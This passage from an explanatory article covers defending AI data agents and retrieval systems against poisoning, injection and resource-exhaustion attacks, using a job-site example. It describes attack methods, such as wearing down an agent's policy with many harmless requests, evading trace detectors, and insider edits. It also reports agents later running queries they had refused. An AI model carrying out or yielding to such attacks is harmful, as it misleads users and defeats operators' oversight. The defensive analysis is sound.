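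Any two of these groups differ by at least 11 people, but adding the first two totals and subtracting the third gives 140,000, twice Alice's salary. A complete check has to consider every combination of past answers, which gets harder as the history grows.

A disclosure budget avoids this by limiting how much each user can learn in total. The simplest version counts queries. Differential privacy is more precise: the database adds random noise to each answer so that one person's data has little effect on it. For a total in which no salary counts for more than $C$, a standard method returns

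$$\sum_i \min(x_i,C)+\mathrm{Laplace}(C/\varepsilon)$$

The second term is random noise with an average size of $C/\varepsilon$. With $C=200{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 2 million. For 10,000 people who earn 50,000 on average, the error is about 0.4% of the total. If John subtracts two such totals to get Alice's 70,000, his result will typically be off by about 3 million. He could ask repeatedly and average out the noise, so the site adds up the $\varepsilon$ of every answer and stops at a limit. With a limit of 1, John gets ten answers.

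The same noise would make the total for an 11-person company useless, so this method suits only large groups. The budget must also carry over between a user's sessions, and two users can still work together and combine their answers. Wang and colleagues name group thresholds, query budgets and differential privacy as missing controls, but didn't test any of them.

In a long session, an agent may also stop following a policy it obeyed earlier, as query results fill the prompt. Wang and colleagues exploited this by sending many harmless requests before the forbidden one. The attack succeeded in up to 64% of tests on the open-source systems and 24% on BigQuery, but never on Databricks. As a simple check, the site can use its log to flag any query that the agent refused and later ran in the same session.

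### Requests that use up resources

An attacker can also make the agent do excessive work without breaking any access rule. Wang and colleagues counted such an attack as a success if the agent used at least about five times the tokens or time of an ordinary task on the same database.

| What the attacker asks for | DataInterpreter | DB-GPT | DeepAnalyze | LAMBDA | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
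| Something that needs one very expensive query | 4% | 32% | 60% | 36% | 24% | 12% |
| The same result from SQL and Python, with every difference resolved | 12% | 20% | 12% | 16% | 40% | Not tested |
| An investigation with many unpromising branches | 4% | 28% | 68% | 48% | 76% | 16% |
| A search that keeps going in circles | 0% | 56% | 24% | 52% | 80% | 0% |

Databricks resisted hijacking best but did worst on the last two. The figures for commercial services are less certain because those services don't expose the token counts and running times needed for the measure.

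The request to compare SQL and Python exploits a difference in arithmetic. With 37 defects in 1,000 items, SQL's integer division gives a defect rate of 0 and Python gives 0.037. An agent that doesn't recognise why the results differ may keep recalculating.

The worst delays came from expensive queries on LAMBDA, where successful attacks took on average 46.2 times as long as an ordinary task. Eight of the 25 tests ran past the 30-minute limit, so the average would have been higher without it. In one of them, the agent tried to pair every row of a 13.8-million-row table with every row of another the same size, about 190 trillion pairs. LAMBDA had no way to cancel an individual query, so the agent stopped responding.

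A time limit inside the database would have ended that query, but it wouldn't stop a long series of short ones. Two hundred two-second queries would each stay under a five-second limit but take almost seven minutes in total. The site therefore also needs to limit the total time, tokens and steps for each task, and each user's daily total. The site can enforce these limits without deciding whether a request is malicious, which would be difficult because honest analysts also ask for thorough investigations. A user who reaches a limit can ask for a higher one.

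### Why most alarms may be false

The other monitors do have to separate attacks from ordinary use, and their false positive rates are easy to underestimate. LangShield's guard, the second model that inspects query results, caught 99.55% of attacks, but its clean record on 150 harmless results still allows a false positive rate of about 2%. Suppose the rate really is 2%, and the job site screens a million query results, 100 of which contain attacks. The guard catches 99.55 attacks on average. It also flags 2% of the 999,900 harmless results, or about 20,000. The share of alarms that are real is

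$$\frac{99.55}{99.55+19{,}998}\approx 0.5\%$$

or one in 200. A better detection rate can't fix this, since perfect detection would add less than one real alarm. What matters is the false positive rate, and demonstrating a low one takes a much larger test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than $p$, the guard has to pass about $3/p$ harmless results without flagging any:

| False positive rate | Harmless results flagged | Real alarms | Harmless test results needed, with none flagged |
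|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |

Automatic blocking would be very disruptive at a 2% false-alarm rate, because an agent that reads 20 results during a task would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Reviewing 20,000 flags by hand, at a minute each, would take one person about two months of full-time work, and almost all of them would be false alarms.

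A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose it flags 1% of harmless results and 90% of attacks, and its errors are independent of the guard's. If the site raises an alarm only when both flag a result, about 200 false alarms remain alongside 90 real ones, so nearly a third of alarms are real. However, the site then misses ten attacks that the guard flagged.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the checks make independent errors. Two language models reading the same posting will often make the same mistake, and John can write text that fools both. Combining a check on the text with a check on what the agent does next should work better. A suspicious job description is weak evidence by itself, but it becomes much stronger if the agent then queries a table unrelated to Alice's question.

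The response can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If a chatbot that should only read data produces a `DELETE`, the site can block the statement automatically. After a weaker signal, the site might leave out the suspicious row or require Alice to confirm any changes for the rest of the session. Patil's system can similarly serve an answer with a notice about trust and monitor more closely, rather than serve it normally or refuse it.

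### Finding the passages behind a wrong answer

User complaints can also raise an alarm. When a user reports a wrong answer, the operators should first check whether the model would have made the mistake anyway. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) does this by asking the model the same question without any retrieved passages, and blames the model if it gives the same wrong answer. This test correctly cleared the knowledge base in 97% of cases where an error had occurred without an attack. The paper doesn't report how often the test wrongly dismisses a real attack.

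If the model's own knowledge doesn't explain a wrong answer, the tracing system RAGOrigin searches for the passages responsible. It needs the question, the answer and the knowledge base, but no access to the internals of the retriever or the answering model.

1. The program ranks all passages by similarity to the question and divides them into groups of five, the number the system normally retrieves.
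2. It has the model answer from each group in turn and stops once half the groups have failed to reproduce the wrong answer. If the first two groups reproduce it and the next two don't, the search ends with 20 passages.
3. It gives each of these passages three scores: its similarity to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question.
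4. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and sorts the passages into two clusters with k-means. The cluster with the higher average is the suspected poison.

In tests with nine attacks on five question sets, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of the planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the harmless ones it examined. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged passages, no attack succeeded on more than 1% of the questions. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight GPUs.

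An earlier method, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge whether each passage caused the wrong answer. It worked about as well as the later method on planted false answers, but on Natural Questions and HotpotQA it missed 54–87% of the passages designed to provoke refusals. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to instructions in those passages that misled the model.

They also attacked RAGOrigin with full knowledge of its design. They padded the planted passages with legitimate text, with text aimed at another question, or with characters chosen to lower two of its three scores. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin still found practically every planted passage and wrongly flagged at most 4% of harmless ones. An attacker can't easily lower the third score, which measures similarity to the question, because a passage must be similar to the question to be retrieved.

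Many of the planted passages contained a copy of the question, which would make the question easy to predict and could make the second score look more effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues still found at least 99% of the planted passages on Natural Questions when they used only the probability of the wrong answer, but they also wrongly flagged up to 15% of harmless ones.

False complaints are a more serious problem. K-means always produces two clusters, so RAGOrigin can flag passages as suspect even if none is poisoned. John could report a correct answer about a rival as wrong, and the site might delete the rival's posting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person check the result before anyone removes a document.

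### Finding the sentence

Deleting a whole passage can also remove useful text, especially if an attacker has changed one line of a long help page. Cui and Liu's system, RAGCharacter, tries to find the exact words that caused the wrong answer. It hides parts of the logged prompt and runs the model again to check whether the wrong answer disappears.

In their example, someone asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney". The prompt contains three passages. The first correctly names Canberra. The second mentions that Sydney is the largest city but not the capital. The third is planted and gives Sydney as the capital. The search goes as follows:

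1. The program hides "Sydney" in the highest-ranked passage that contains it, which is the honest second one. If the answer doesn't change, a broader search starts.
2. It hides whole passages one at a time. Hiding the third one weakens the wrong answer most.
3. Within that passage, it hides one sentence at a time and finds that "Australia's capital is Sydney" matters most.
4. It tests shorter parts of the sentence, repeatedly cutting the text in half, until it has a short stretch whose removal prevents the error.

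The program tests at most five passages, five sentences and twelve shorter phrases per round, then makes up to six cuts. If the wrong answer persists, it leaves the first stretch hidden and searches again, for up to three rounds.

Cui and Liu used a character-level F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely the marked text matched the planted text. Across five attacks, average scores were 0.86–0.98 on Natural Questions and 0.69–0.96 on MS-MARCO. Up to 13% of the marked text on Natural Questions, and up to 23% on MS-MARCO, had not been planted. RAGOrigin, which was built to mark whole passages, scored at most 0.14 on Natural Questions. When Cui and Liu added a step to extract a phrase from the passage it chose, its scores rose to 0.38–0.82 in a comparison on four open models.

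RAGCharacter uses the wrong answer to decide where to search, so it works best when the planted passage states that answer outright. Cui and Liu acknowledge that this may make it better at tracing explicitly worded attacks. A claim that an attacker splits over two passages would be harder to trace, and they leave such cases to future work.

The method also requires a wrong answer to trace. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 88–97% of the attacked questions, so it seldom repeated a planted claim. A refusal is safer than a false answer, but it may be what the attacker wants. A site should therefore also watch for sudden rises in refusals on one subject.

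### Looking for the attacker's answer in advance

RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter both start from a known error. TRACE, from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, looks for the attacker's answer before the model replies. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the probability that the model will begin "Yes, the answer is:". With $x_i$ for the token's embedding and $y$ for that phrase, the influence is

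$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\big\rVert_2$$

The program takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. It keeps the phrases that appear in several passages, then puts each one in place of $y$ and repeats the measurement. If the same influential tokens again appear across passages, it raises an alarm.

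On PoisonedRAG, with five planted passages per question, one TRACE setting detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models tested. Another kept the average false positive rate below 8%. No single setting did both. A balanced one detected about 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of questions whose passages were all harmless. When Chen and colleagues chose 17 sets of passages in which at least three legitimate texts supported the same correct answer, the false positive rate rose to 39%. TRACE can detect that passages push the model toward one answer, but not whether that answer is false.

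Those rates are far too high for an automatic block. TRACE may be more useful once there is another reason for suspicion, because it often reveals what the attacker wanted. About 90% of its alarms on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and over 70% on HotpotQA, included part of the attacker's answer. Operators could search the knowledge base and logs for that text. The method needs the model's gradients, and it should miss attacks that plant only one passage, since nothing would recur.

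### Checking documents at intake

Tracing identifies a passage, but operators also need to know who supplied it. RAGShield, Patil's system for government knowledge bases, records this before indexing. Each document arrives with a signed record of its source, the time, a trust level from 0.1 to 1.0, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone later changes the text, the hash no longer matches. The system rejects unsigned and forged documents. It also removes invisible text before computing the hash, and blocks the document if this removes more than 20% of the content.

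The trust level $\tau$ also affects retrieval:

$$\mathrm{score}'=\mathrm{sim}(q,d)\cdot\tau(d)^{\alpha}$$

Patil used $\alpha=1$. A public comment with similarity 0.9 and trust level 0.3 scores 0.27, so it ranks below an official page with similarity 0.7 and trust level 0.8, which scores 0.56. This weighting would help on the job site if John contradicted a help page, but it wouldn't help Alice choose between two job descriptions with the same trust level.

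A signature identifies a document's source but doesn't show that the document is true, so RAGShield also compares new documents with existing ones. It flags a document that is similar to an authoritative text but not nearly identical, has too few similar documents to support it, or differs too much from others on the subject. A document reporting a legitimate policy change could easily meet the same criteria.

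Patil tested RAGShield, using simulated signatures, on 500 Natural Questions passages with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. Without a defence, attacks succeeded on 8–13% of questions. With the full system, no attacks of the first five types succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.9%. Signatures alone stopped outsiders but made no difference against insiders with valid keys. The content checks alone also stopped all five types, so the test doesn't show that signatures added any protection. The system raised no false alarms, but the test included no honest policy changes.

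A sixth attack got through because the content checks examined only new documents. An insider changed one number in each of 20 existing documents, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. Patil proposes storing the hash of every approved document and requiring a new approval after any change, but didn't test this.

Patil also claims that signing a share $p$ of the documents limits the attack success rate to $1-p$ times its undefended level. This holds if everything is signed, since an attacker without a key can't add anything, but it doesn't follow for a partly signed collection. PoisonedRAG needed only five passages among millions, so an attacker could still add enough passages to a site that signs 99% of its documents but accepts unsigned ones.

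The job site benefits mainly when investigating an attack. John has a genuine account, so his posting would pass a signature check, but once the operators trace the false claim to that posting, they can immediately find everything else he has submitted.

### Deleting the source is not enough

The operators delete John's posting, but Alice gets the same wrong answer the next day. The retriever searches stored passages and embeddings, which can remain after the source is deleted.

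Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a post whose title means "Data poisoning and knowledge-base contamination", demonstrates this with an invented refund policy. The approved version allowed 30 days for a refund, and an unreviewed edit changed this to 180. Eric ran five queries at each of four stages:

| Stage | Version in force | Version the model received |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 30 days | 30 days |
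| After the edit reached the index | 180 days | 180 days |
| After Eric revoked the edit | 30 days | 180 days, in all five runs |
| After a rebuild | 30 days | 30 days |

The result in the third row follows from the experiment's design, because the searchable copy changed only when Eric rebuilt it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often real systems fail this way, but it shows why an administration page that lists the source as revoked can't confirm a clean-up.

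A real site may hold several kinds of copies of a document, including passages, index entries, cached results and backups. Eric notes that old versions can also survive by accident, such as when a rebuild fails, a queue gets stuck or a cache keeps its contents too long. The operators have to mark every copy as invalid, rebuild the index or switch to a clean one, and then repeat a fixed set of questions. They should check which passages the system retrieves, because the model may give the right answer by chance while the poisoned text is still in its prompt.

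Operators also have to undo any changes the injected text caused. If an agent replaced Alice's email address after reading John's posting, deleting the posting won't restore the old address. They need to search the log for every session that retrieved the posting, check each change the agent made afterwards, and put back the old values.
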